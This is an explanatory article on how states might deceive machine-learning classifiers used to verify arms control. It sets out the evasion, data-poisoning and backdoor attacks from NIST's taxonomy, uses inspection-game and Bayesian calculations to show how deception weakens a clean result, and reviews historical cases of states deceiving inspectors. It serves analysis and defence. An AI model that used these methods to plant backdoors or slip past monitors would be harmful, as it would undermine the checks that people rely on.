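# How States Could Deceive Machine Learning Used to Verify Arms Control

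## How arms control is verified and where machine learning comes in

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states may build, test or keep. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state complies. Governments and international inspectorates use on-site inspectors, cameras and seals inside plants, seismometers, satellites and trade records, and some now use machine learning to sort the evidence. A state that intends to cheat has always had reason to deceive inspectors, and it may now also gain from deceiving the software that helps them choose what to examine.

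### From declaration to inspection

Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of its sites, materials or transfers. Others then check the account, and if something does not fit, they ask questions or inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works for nuclear material. States report how much they hold and where. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of each plant, and keep the plant under surveillance.

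These inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful. Safeguards are the measures it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle. Staff gather information about a state and compare it with the state's declarations, choose measures that suit that state, carry them out, note any inconsistencies, and then draw a conclusion about whether the state is meeting its obligations.

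The IAEA (2022) concedes in its *Safeguards Glossary* that absolute assurance is impossible, and aims instead for credible assurance and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Under a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, inspectors try to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Inspectors can count and measure at declared plants, but to find a secret plant, which could be anywhere, they must search large amounts of imagery and records, most of which show nothing of interest. Baker notes that they also depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies for this search.

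A clerk's mistake can produce an anomaly as well as a violation can, so an anomaly is a reason to ask the state for an explanation. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that 144 of the 191 states had in force, inspectors may visit a place to settle a question or an inconsistency. They must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. If the state's explanations remain inadequate, the agency may carry out a special inspection. If the state refuses to let inspectors in, an anomaly can stay unresolved, however good the sensor that detected it. In an exchange over access early in 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

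Other agreements have their own bodies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, is preparing for a 1996 treaty that has not yet entered into force. It runs a network of about 300 sensor stations. According to Baker, these detect the waves and airborne particles that nuclear tests produce, which analysts use to infer where a test took place. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles and inspects chemical plants.

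States also check on each other directly with their own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Baker reports that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) relied on satellites and presumably spies to verify some of their arms treaties, and added declarations and on-site inspections for others.

### How a classifier sorts evidence

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as an image or a signal, to a category. *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (Lueck 2019) contrasts machine learning with older software, for which a programmer had to write every rule in advance. Nobody can write rules for every way a reactor building may look from above, so developers collect examples and people label each one, for instance as "reactor" or "no reactor". A training algorithm runs the examples through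 the model, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. In a deep neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress, the early layers come to respond to edges, later ones to corners and contours, and still later ones to parts of an object. The developers then test the model on labelled examples it was not trained on. If the results are good enough, they use it on new material.

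An image classifier outputs a set of probabilities. In Lueck's example, a model gives an image a 9 per cent chance of showing a car, 72 per cent a person and 19 per cent an animal, and the programmer has to decide how to use them. In verification, this mostly means deciding which images analysts look at first. They start with those that score above some threshold and look at the rest later or never.

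The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), so some automated sorting is necessary. But there are good reasons to leave the judgement to a person. Accusing another government of cheating is a serious step, and a probability alone is a poor basis for it. Lueck describes the rules inside a deep network as a mathematical model with thousands or even millions of parameters, which even its developers cannot always follow. Secret weapons plants are also rare, so developers have few real examples to train on, and a model that fits a small set of examples too closely does badly on anything new.

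### Detection rates and false alarms

Two rates measure how well such a model sorts cases: the detection rate, which is the share of real violations or target objects it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

Suppose that 10 images in a batch of 10,000 show something that matters, and that a model has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 9 of the 10, along with about 100 of the 9,990 harmless images. More than 90 per cent of the flags are then false, so a flag alone is far too weak a basis for an accusation. The model still saves the analyst a lot of time, because opening about 109 images instead of 10,000 is enough to see nine of the ten that matter. The tenth is among the roughly 9,891 unflagged images, which nobody may ever open, and a state with something to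 hide would want its own image to be there.

Inspectors reasoned in these terms long before they had classifiers. When it tests nuclear accounts, the IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value such as 1 per cent, and it plans its samples to reach a chosen probability of detection. The basic formula for the number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to get the amount it wants. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. The agency treats 8 kilograms as the amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, so a state would have to empty at least four containers. Inspectors must check 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least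 one of those four, or 16 for a 50 per cent chance.

The formula assumes that measurement exposes every emptied container the inspectors pick. If it does, a state gains little from cleverness, because the inspectors choose at random and nobody can predict which containers they will skip. A classifier's detection rate lacks this protection, because developers measure it on test examples and it applies to new cases only to the extent that they resemble those examples. If a state learns what kind of case the model misses, the rate measured in the laboratory no longer describes the model's performance in the field.

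### Where a state can interfere

The standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by several criteria, including whether they occur during training or after deployment and what the attacker must control. Verification evidence travels from a site through a sensor and a data link to a model and an analyst, and a state can interfere at several of these points.

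| What the state does | What it must control | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the activity itself | Its own site | None; the model works as intended |
| Alters what reaches the sensor | The scene in front of the sensor | Evasion, if the change makes the model err |
| Alters the data on the way | The sensor or its data link | The break-in is an ordinary cyberattack; the altered data may serve for evasion |
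| Corrupts the training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | Data poisoning |
| Plants a trigger in training and shows it later | Some training examples and the later input | Backdoor |

Hiding an activity is the oldest of these methods and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Most of the concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary would have made as much sense in 1970 as they do now. They include falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, and blocking inspectors' access. If the sensor picks up no trace of the activity, neither a model nor a human looking at the same image would find it.

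Evasion means deceiving a finished model through the inputs it receives. An input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it is called an adversarial example. In the best-known image experiments, the change can be too small for a person to notice, but it need not be. Vassilev and colleagues also cite physical cases, such as stickers on road signs, and a commercial model that screened web pages for phishing, the theft of passwords through fake sites. The commercial case is relevant to verification because the model passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple methods such as cropping and blurring, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The case is weak evidence about what a government would do, since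 states have more money and patience than fraudsters, but it suggests that elaborate laboratory attacks are a poor guide to what attackers try first.

Inspectorates use data authentication to provide technical proof that data came from a given sensor and that nobody changed them in transit. The IAEA does not base its safeguards conclusions on information from equipment with a compromised security-critical component. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer systems to conventional cybersecurity, but such attacks also matter for machine learning, since a state that could replace a camera's images could choose replacements that the model passes as harmless. Authentication can show that a particular camera recorded a picture, but not that the scene was genuine.

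Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model later makes errors, either generally or on a few chosen cases. The IAEA's list of concealment methods has no close counterpart. In verification, the risk depends on where the training examples come from. An inspectorate that trains a model on pictures and records from declared sites is relying in part on material that the inspected states have shaped.

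A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. It usually enters through poisoned training data, but a supplier with access to the model or its code could also insert it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Needing both makes the attacks difficult to carry out. It also makes them hard to find, because a model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test as long as the trigger is rare in ordinary use.

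How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. A state under inspection would normally have even less to work with, because the inspectorate does not let it test images and has no reason to tell it which ones the model flagged. Secrecy protects the model only partly, because adversarial examples made for one model sometimes work on another. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case, so a high success rate in these experiments does not show what a state could achieve against a model it has never seen. Defenders also lack the kind of guarantees that cryptography offers, because most defences, in NIST's judgement, rest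 on trial and error.

### Fooling the model and fooling the analyst

A person can usually still recognise what an adversarial image shows, so altering images would achieve little if analysts checked every one. It can succeed when a model selects which images analysts open, because they may never see the altered ones. A good decoy or a well-hidden plant, however, can deceive both the model and the analyst, and a more robust model would not necessarily help.

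A state can also target the people who read the model's output rather than the model itself. It can offer an innocent explanation for a flagged building, and analysts who have already checked a hundred false alarms may be inclined to accept it. It can also dispute the flag. An inspector can defend a measurement by showing how the instrument works and repeating the reading, but a deep network's score is harder to defend to a hostile government. Inspectors who want to pursue the matter will need other evidence from the site.

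## What theory says about detection when the other side adapts

A classifier's laboratory detection rate is an average over its test examples, so it depends on the mix of examples. In an illustrative test set of 1,000 images of known weapons plants, 900 show an ordinary layout and 100 an unusual one. A model that finds 98 per cent of the ordinary plants and 20 per cent of the unusual ones has a measured detection rate of 90 per cent. That rate is a fair forecast as long as new plants come in the same proportions. But a government planning a secret plant can choose its layout, and if it knows or guesses which layout the model usually misses and uses it, the detection rate falls to 20 per cent.

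Average rates are a good guide when no one is acting strategically. Faulty light bulbs, for example, turn up in a factory's sample about as often as on the production line. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish arms control inspections from quality control because quality control has no strategic opponent. They add that engineers sometimes still use the mathematics of inspection, by assuming that equipment will fail in the most damaging way possible.

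The 20 per cent is a lower limit, and the actual figure may be higher. A state that knows nothing about the model may build an ordinary plant, or the unusual layout may cost too much. But inspectors can rarely tell how much the state knows, so they need to plan without relying on its ignorance.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who checks whether another party keeps to a legal obligation it may want to break, and assumes that this party would plan any violation strategically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) notes that ordinary statistics is not enough because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

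Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a very simple version. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that violates the agreement gains d if inspectors miss the violation and loses b if they detect it. If β is the probability that they miss it, the state can expect

dβ − b(1 − β)

from cheating. It complies if this is below zero, which is the case when

β < b/(b + d)

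False alarms harm both sides, so if inspectors were certain that the state complied, they would do better not to check at all. The state would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that when both sides decide at the same time, steady compliance is not a stable outcome, and the state violates the agreement with some probability. The inspector can solve this by moving first and credibly announcing the false-alarm rate at which inspections will operate. The best choice is the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains from cheating. At a lower rate, inspectors would miss too many violations to deter cheating, and a higher rate would only produce more false alarms.

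In what game theorists call inspector leadership, the inspector commits to a plan, assumes the state will look for its best reply, and judges the plan by the result. Krieger and co-authors apply the same standard to the IAEA. They consider its safeguards effective if legal behaviour is the state's equilibrium strategy, meaning the state has no reason to depart from it.

An inspectorate can announce a plan and still keep part of it secret. Suppose it has two classifiers. Classifier A detects 90 per cent of plants that a state hides by one method and 20 per cent of those it hides by another, and for classifier B the figures are reversed. If the inspectorate always uses A, the state can choose the second method and face only a 20 per cent risk of detection. If the inspectorate tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each site and keeps the result secret, the risk is 55 per cent whichever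 method the state picks, even if the state knows everything else about the plan. Running both classifiers on every site would detect more plants, but it would also give analysts more false alarms.

The timing of visits raises a similar problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models inspectors who have fewer visits than periods to cover and a state that can count the visits. With two periods, one visit and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, inspectors should visit in the first period only one time in three, because the state can cheat safely once they have used their visit. If they commit to these odds, the state complies while a visit is still to come and cheats only after the last one. Von Stengel also proves that the best plan is the same whether or not the state has already cheated unnoticed, so inspectors do not need to know whether it has. A classifier that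 screens every new satellite image is not limited to a fixed number of visits, but the analysts who follow up its flags can run out of time.

Avenhaus also calculates how much it helps to hide an inspection from the state. In his example, a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and one surprise check takes place before it. The state gains more the longer its violation goes undetected. If the surprise check never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, and the state can see it take place, the penalty has to exceed half of a full year's gain to keep the state compliant. If the state cannot see the check, a penalty of about 37 per cent of a year's gain is enough.

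These results depend on inspections being as random in practice as they are in theory. Avenhaus tested a related model on ticket inspectors in Munich, where fines should have covered the cost of the checks but, according to the city treasurer, covered only about half. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone.

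### What a clean result is worth

How much should it reassure anyone when the model does not flag a site? In an illustrative case, 5 of 10,000 sites, or 1 in 2,000, are in violation. The model's false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. Its detection rate is 95 per cent on ordinary data and 40 per cent if the five violating states have deceived it.

| | Detection rate 95% | Detection rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
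| Violations flagged | 4.75 | 2 |
| Innocent sites flagged | about 100 | about 100 |
| All sites flagged | about 105 | about 102 |
| Chance that an unflagged site is in violation | about 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Reduction from 1 in 2,000 | about 20-fold | about 1.7-fold |

The reduction follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A clean result divides the odds of a violation by

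(1 − false-alarm rate)/(1 − detection rate)

This ratio is about 20 (0.99/0.05) without deception and about 1.7 (0.99/0.60) with it. Deception therefore turns a clean result from strong evidence of compliance into very weak evidence.

The inspectorate may not notice the change, because it sees about 102 flags instead of 105, and false alarms alone would typically vary by about 10 between batches. If it keeps using the laboratory figure of 95 per cent, it will also misjudge sites it already suspects. Suppose other evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance that a site is in violation. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent, which would seem to settle the matter. With a rate of 40 per cent, the chance is still 13 per cent after a clean result, enough to justify an inspection.

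Even a suspicion of deception removes most of the reassurance from a clean result. An analyst who thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 95 or 40 per cent should expect the model to miss 32.5 per cent of violations, so a clean result reduces the odds of a violation only about threefold. The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how far deception lowers a real model's detection rate.

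### Several layers of detection

An inspectorate can add further layers, such as a second model, another type of sensor or a check of trade records. Suppose deception has reduced each of three layers to a detection rate of 40 per cent. If the layers fail independently, all three miss a violation with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so together they detect about 78 per cent of violations. If they all fail on the same cases, the total is still 40 per cent. If their failures overlap as little as possible, they could in principle detect every violation.

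It is risky to assume that detection methods fail independently when a state can choose what they have to detect. A plant inside a mountain is hidden from every satellite, and an earthquake can mask the signal of a small explosion at several seismic stations at once. Classifiers trained on the same images may share blind spots. Tests on ordinary data cannot rule this out, because two models whose errors look unrelated in those tests may still both fail on an image that a state has designed to evade detection.

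Extra layers also add false alarms. If the inspectorate follows up every site that any of the three layers flags, and the layers' false alarms are independent, the number of innocent sites on the list rises from about 100 to almost 300. In the worst case, analysts have about three times the work and find no more violations than before. Layers are most useful when a state has to defeat each one in a quite different way. For example, a roof hides equipment from a satellite but does not change the supplier's invoices.

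### Why deterrence can survive imperfect detection

A state that has a good chance of getting away with a violation may still decide against it. In Avenhaus's game, the detection rate that inspectors need to deter a violation is d/(b + d), where d is the gain from cheating and b is the penalty if caught. If the penalty equals the gain, they need more than 50 per cent, and if the penalty is three times the gain, 25 per cent is enough. If deceiving the model lowers the detection rate from 95 per cent to 40 per cent, the penalty needed to deter the state rises from about a nineteenth of the gain to one and a half times the gain.

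Detection in this sense means that inspectors establish the violation and other states act on it. If the inspected state can explain away a model's flag or refuse inspectors access, the detection rate that matters for deterrence is lower than the model's.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar calculation for an agreement between two countries to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an advance that the other side discovers in time 1.0. With these assumed values, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery makes cheating no better than cooperating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would require about six times as much monitoring. Low detection rates are therefore acceptable for an agreement whose main purpose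 is to discourage cheating, but much less so if a single undetected violation would be a disaster.

The IAEA's detection targets can be modest. Its glossary gives the example of verifying fresh fuel with a 50 per cent probability of detecting gross defects, meaning items missing all or most of their material. In an account of safeguards from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained that physics alone cannot determine the right detection and false-alarm probabilities, because they are partly a matter of policy. It added that safeguards must be effective and that states must also see them as effective.

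A state that cannot test its deception on the inspectorate's model may overestimate the risk of detection and comply, even though the deception would have succeeded. But if a state has found a weakness, perhaps by obtaining a copy of the model, a published detection rate of 95 per cent will not deter it, and inspectors may wrongly believe that deterrence is working.

The penalty is uncertain too, and a better classifier would not make it more certain. The same IAEA account warned that detection might not be a meaningful risk for a state that expected no effective sanctions. It noted that governments are very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish a violation, and that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective.

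Some arms control officials and political scientists object to the whole approach because it treats states that have ratified a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that there is no other way to show that compliance is stable, because one can't tell whether a state has a reason to violate the agreement without working out what it would gain.

### A race between concealment and detection

The calculations so far take the detection rate as fixed, although both sides go on improving their methods. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race. Their Relative Advantage Index is

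RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a state's ability to develop nuclear weapons undetected, and D(t) is everyone else's ability to detect that development. P covers methods of concealment and tools that make a weapons programme smaller and easier to run, such as 3D printing and AI systems that can replace scarce experts. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, in favour of detection. They chose these values to reflect a general view among specialists that detection is ahead. Nobody has measured either ability, and the scale has no units.

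P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies improve general-purpose technology continuously. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to invest in detection after a crisis. In the basic version, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. A "moonshot" investment programme adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and also makes detection more sensitive to each point of advantage. Three growth rates for P, each with and without the moonshot, give six scenarios. P initially doubles about every three years in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". In Limited AI, language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level that real models have since passed.

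The index determines the probability that a secret programme is detected. Without the moonshot, the formula is

detection probability = 0.10 + 0.90/(1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

At the start, concealment is 30 points behind and detection is almost certain. The chance of detection falls to 55 per cent when the two sides are level and to about 12 per cent when concealment is 10 points ahead. The results therefore depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt at a secret programme every 20 years on average. In their "opportunistic" version, the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead, because the risk of detection no longer deters some states.

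| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| Moonshot | 0.3% | 12% | 32% |
| Basic detection, opportunistic states | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Moonshot, opportunistic states | 0.3% | 12% | 59% |

In the Limited AI scenario, concealment overtakes detection after a little more than six years without the moonshot, and the moonshot prevents this for the whole decade. In the Transformative AI scenario, the equations give a crossing at about 1.1 years without the moonshot and 1.4 years with it, a delay of only a few months. The 33 per cent is also close to the maximum for a constant rate of attempts, since the result would be only 36 per cent even if concealment were far ahead from the first day. The figures of 59 and 76 per cent are much higher because of the extra attempts, so in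 this model the loss of deterrence does more damage than the loss of detection alone.

Allison and Herzog write that the index is "not intended as a predictive tool", so its percentages should not be read as forecasts. When they varied their assumptions, the three AI scenarios stayed in the same order, but the size of the risk changed a great deal. The expected number of undetected attempts more than doubled when they raised the assumed opportunism boost from 1 to 5 (their standard value is 3). The contrast between smooth growth and occasional steps is also an assumption. Inspectorates can use general-purpose AI too, and Allison and Herzog accept that it might greatly improve surveillance. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme, which would slow P. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is now so widely available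 that most states will already have people who can use it.

The rate of attempts is tied most directly to real events. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically capable states has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives about 0.05 new programmes a year. As a check, they count four clandestine efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, the rate is about 0.06 a year, close to the assumed one. But this count includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate is higher if others have stayed hidden.

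## How states have deceived inspectors and satellites

Eight cases of deception by states are well documented, from the Soviet biological weapons programme to a group of Russian monitoring stations that stopped sending data in 2019. The governments involved filed false declarations, disguised sites, removed evidence, delayed inspectors and withheld data. Most used more than one of these methods, often starting with a false declaration, then removing evidence and stalling once inspectors came close.

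### Declarations that left out the weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, came into force in 1975 without inspectors. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but the text the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated left it out, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

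In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) recalled that people in the West knew little about him and at first treated his information with caution. The American and British governments protested to Moscow in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply. When Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, took the text to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation by CISSM (2019). *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network) describes Soviet records showing that officials chose to continue the concealment even after Pasechnik had begun to reveal details.

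In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had removed or cleaned equipment, gave civilian explanations for what remained, and used up much of the available time. The visitors still saw things that did not fit vaccine research, such as chambers for testing aerosols, and left convinced that the programme was offensive but unable to prove it. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account, and Boris Yeltsin's government admitted to the programme that year. The treaty had by then been in force for 17 years, 14 of them before the first defector arrived. Foreign inspectors have never seen the main military laboratories, and most of what outsiders know still comes from Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

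Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, had inspectors. IAEA staff visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year in the 1980s and found the declared reactor fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and elsewhere. Baker reviewed the track record of the safeguards of the time and found that they concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and governments greatly strengthened safeguards as a result.

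After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and gave inspectors much wider rights. Iraq's first nuclear declaration left out its enrichment programme, but an engineer who had defected told American officials about it. In June, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing trucks that carried enrichment equipment away. In September, inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days in a dispute over them.

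Inspectors took longer to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq denied having produced any, so inspectors added up what foreign companies had sold it. The sales included about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. It admitted production in July 1995. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

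These lies also made later true statements hard to believe. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 and kept few records, so when it later said it had no such weapons left, it could not prove it. American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Satellite images contributed to the mistaken belief that Iraq still had them. Analysts had noticed what looked like growing activity at suspected chemical sites, but a US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the apparent growth may only have reflected more frequent photography.

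Chemical analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration within months. In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, roughly 90 grams, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and swabbed the equipment. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, and the waste did not match the plutonium it had presented.

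The inspectors now knew that the account was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images appeared to show waste stores that North Korea had covered, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how it had operated the reactor. The original discrepancy remains unresolved.

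Syria never convinced the OPCW that it had declared all its chemical weapons, but the Assad government avoided the consequences for as long as it stayed in power. When Syria joined the organisation in 2013, it declared weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW has since found reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026). A special team began trying to correct the declaration's shortcomings in 2014. According to a January report by the OPCW (2026), the organisation had raised 26 issues since then and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

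The weapons themselves turned up only after Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that the war between the United States, Israel and Iran forced an OPCW team to leave Syria in March 2026. In May, inspectors reached several undeclared sites and found dozens of bombs, rockets and other munitions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the new government had helped them with access and documents (UN Geneva, 2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports that the authorities have detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, including major generals.

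By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In October, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, reported that the government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents. The full size of the old stockpile may still be hard to establish, because after Assad fell Israel bombed some of what remained.

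### Sites that states disguised or emptied

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised the United States, although American satellites were watching the test site. In 1995 American satellite images had shown preparations for a test, and American diplomats had used them to press India to call it off, which also showed the Indian government what the satellites could detect. Three years later India hid its preparations or made them look routine, and its officials gave American visitors reassuring answers. India had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test-ban treaty, so it broke no agreement, but it had defeated the kind of national technical means that treaties rely on.

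Nobody exposed the deception before the tests, which India announced itself. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the CIA's inquiry, criticised analysts for assuming that India's new government would not keep its campaign promises. He also said the satellites were collecting more images than people could read.

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, which the IAEA calls the Dair Alzour site, is the best-documented case of a building altered to mislead satellites. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence found it. From 2001, American intelligence had information about contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear organisations, but not about any particular site. In 2005, it received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and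 found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. They checked older images, but the only good one showed the building already complete on the outside.

Nothing about the building's exterior suggested a reactor. After finishing the main hall, Syria added a light roof and thin outer walls, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could not see the massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system they would have expected. In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building and some before the outer walls went up. The photographs showed a reactor, and analysts confirmed that it was in this building by matching the windows, doors and ducts to satellite images. US officials would not say who had taken the photographs.

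Israel bombed the site in September 2007. Over the following weeks, Syria covered the ruins, removed equipment, and demolished and buried what was left. It later put up a new building on top. But the demolition exposed the reinforced concrete structures inside, which matched the ground photographs.

The American officials were very sure that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria meant it for weapons, because they had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor any work on a bomb. On the same day, the White House declared in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that there was good reason to believe the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". Eighteen years later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons but said that the intentions behind it "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026,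 *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The IAEA heard of the allegations only in 2008, months after the strike, and it later complained about the delay. Its inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. Syria told them the building had been a missile-related military installation, and it refused further access. The agency therefore had to test Syria's account against what little was left. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that the inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency judged this improbable given the particles' form and distribution.

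The water supply did not fit Syria's account either. Syria said that the pumps by the river served a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. Before then, pipes ran to the building and back to the river, and the pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor.

Syria's purchases raised similar doubts. Its atomic energy commission had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the commission stopped the remaining deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA (2010) noted that the barite, along with the graphite and pumping equipment Syria had tried to buy, could help build a reactor. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very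 likely" a reactor. Its board then found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

Sampling also exposed a much smaller deception. In 2008 and 2009 the agency found uranium particles at a small Syrian research reactor that did not match anything in Syria's declared inventory. Syria offered two explanations, and further sampling supported neither. In November 2009 it admitted that it had produced tens of grams of a uranium compound in unreported experiments, which were too small for satellite images to reveal.

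Syria was more successful at hiding the reactor's fuel. At the 2008 briefing, a journalist asked where the uranium would have come from, and the officials had nothing they could share. The IAEA named three other sites that might have had links to the reactor, but in 2011 it could not say what kind of sites they were. Assad let inspectors take samples there in 2024, and at one site they found processed uranium particles, some of which pointed to an early step in making fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2025).

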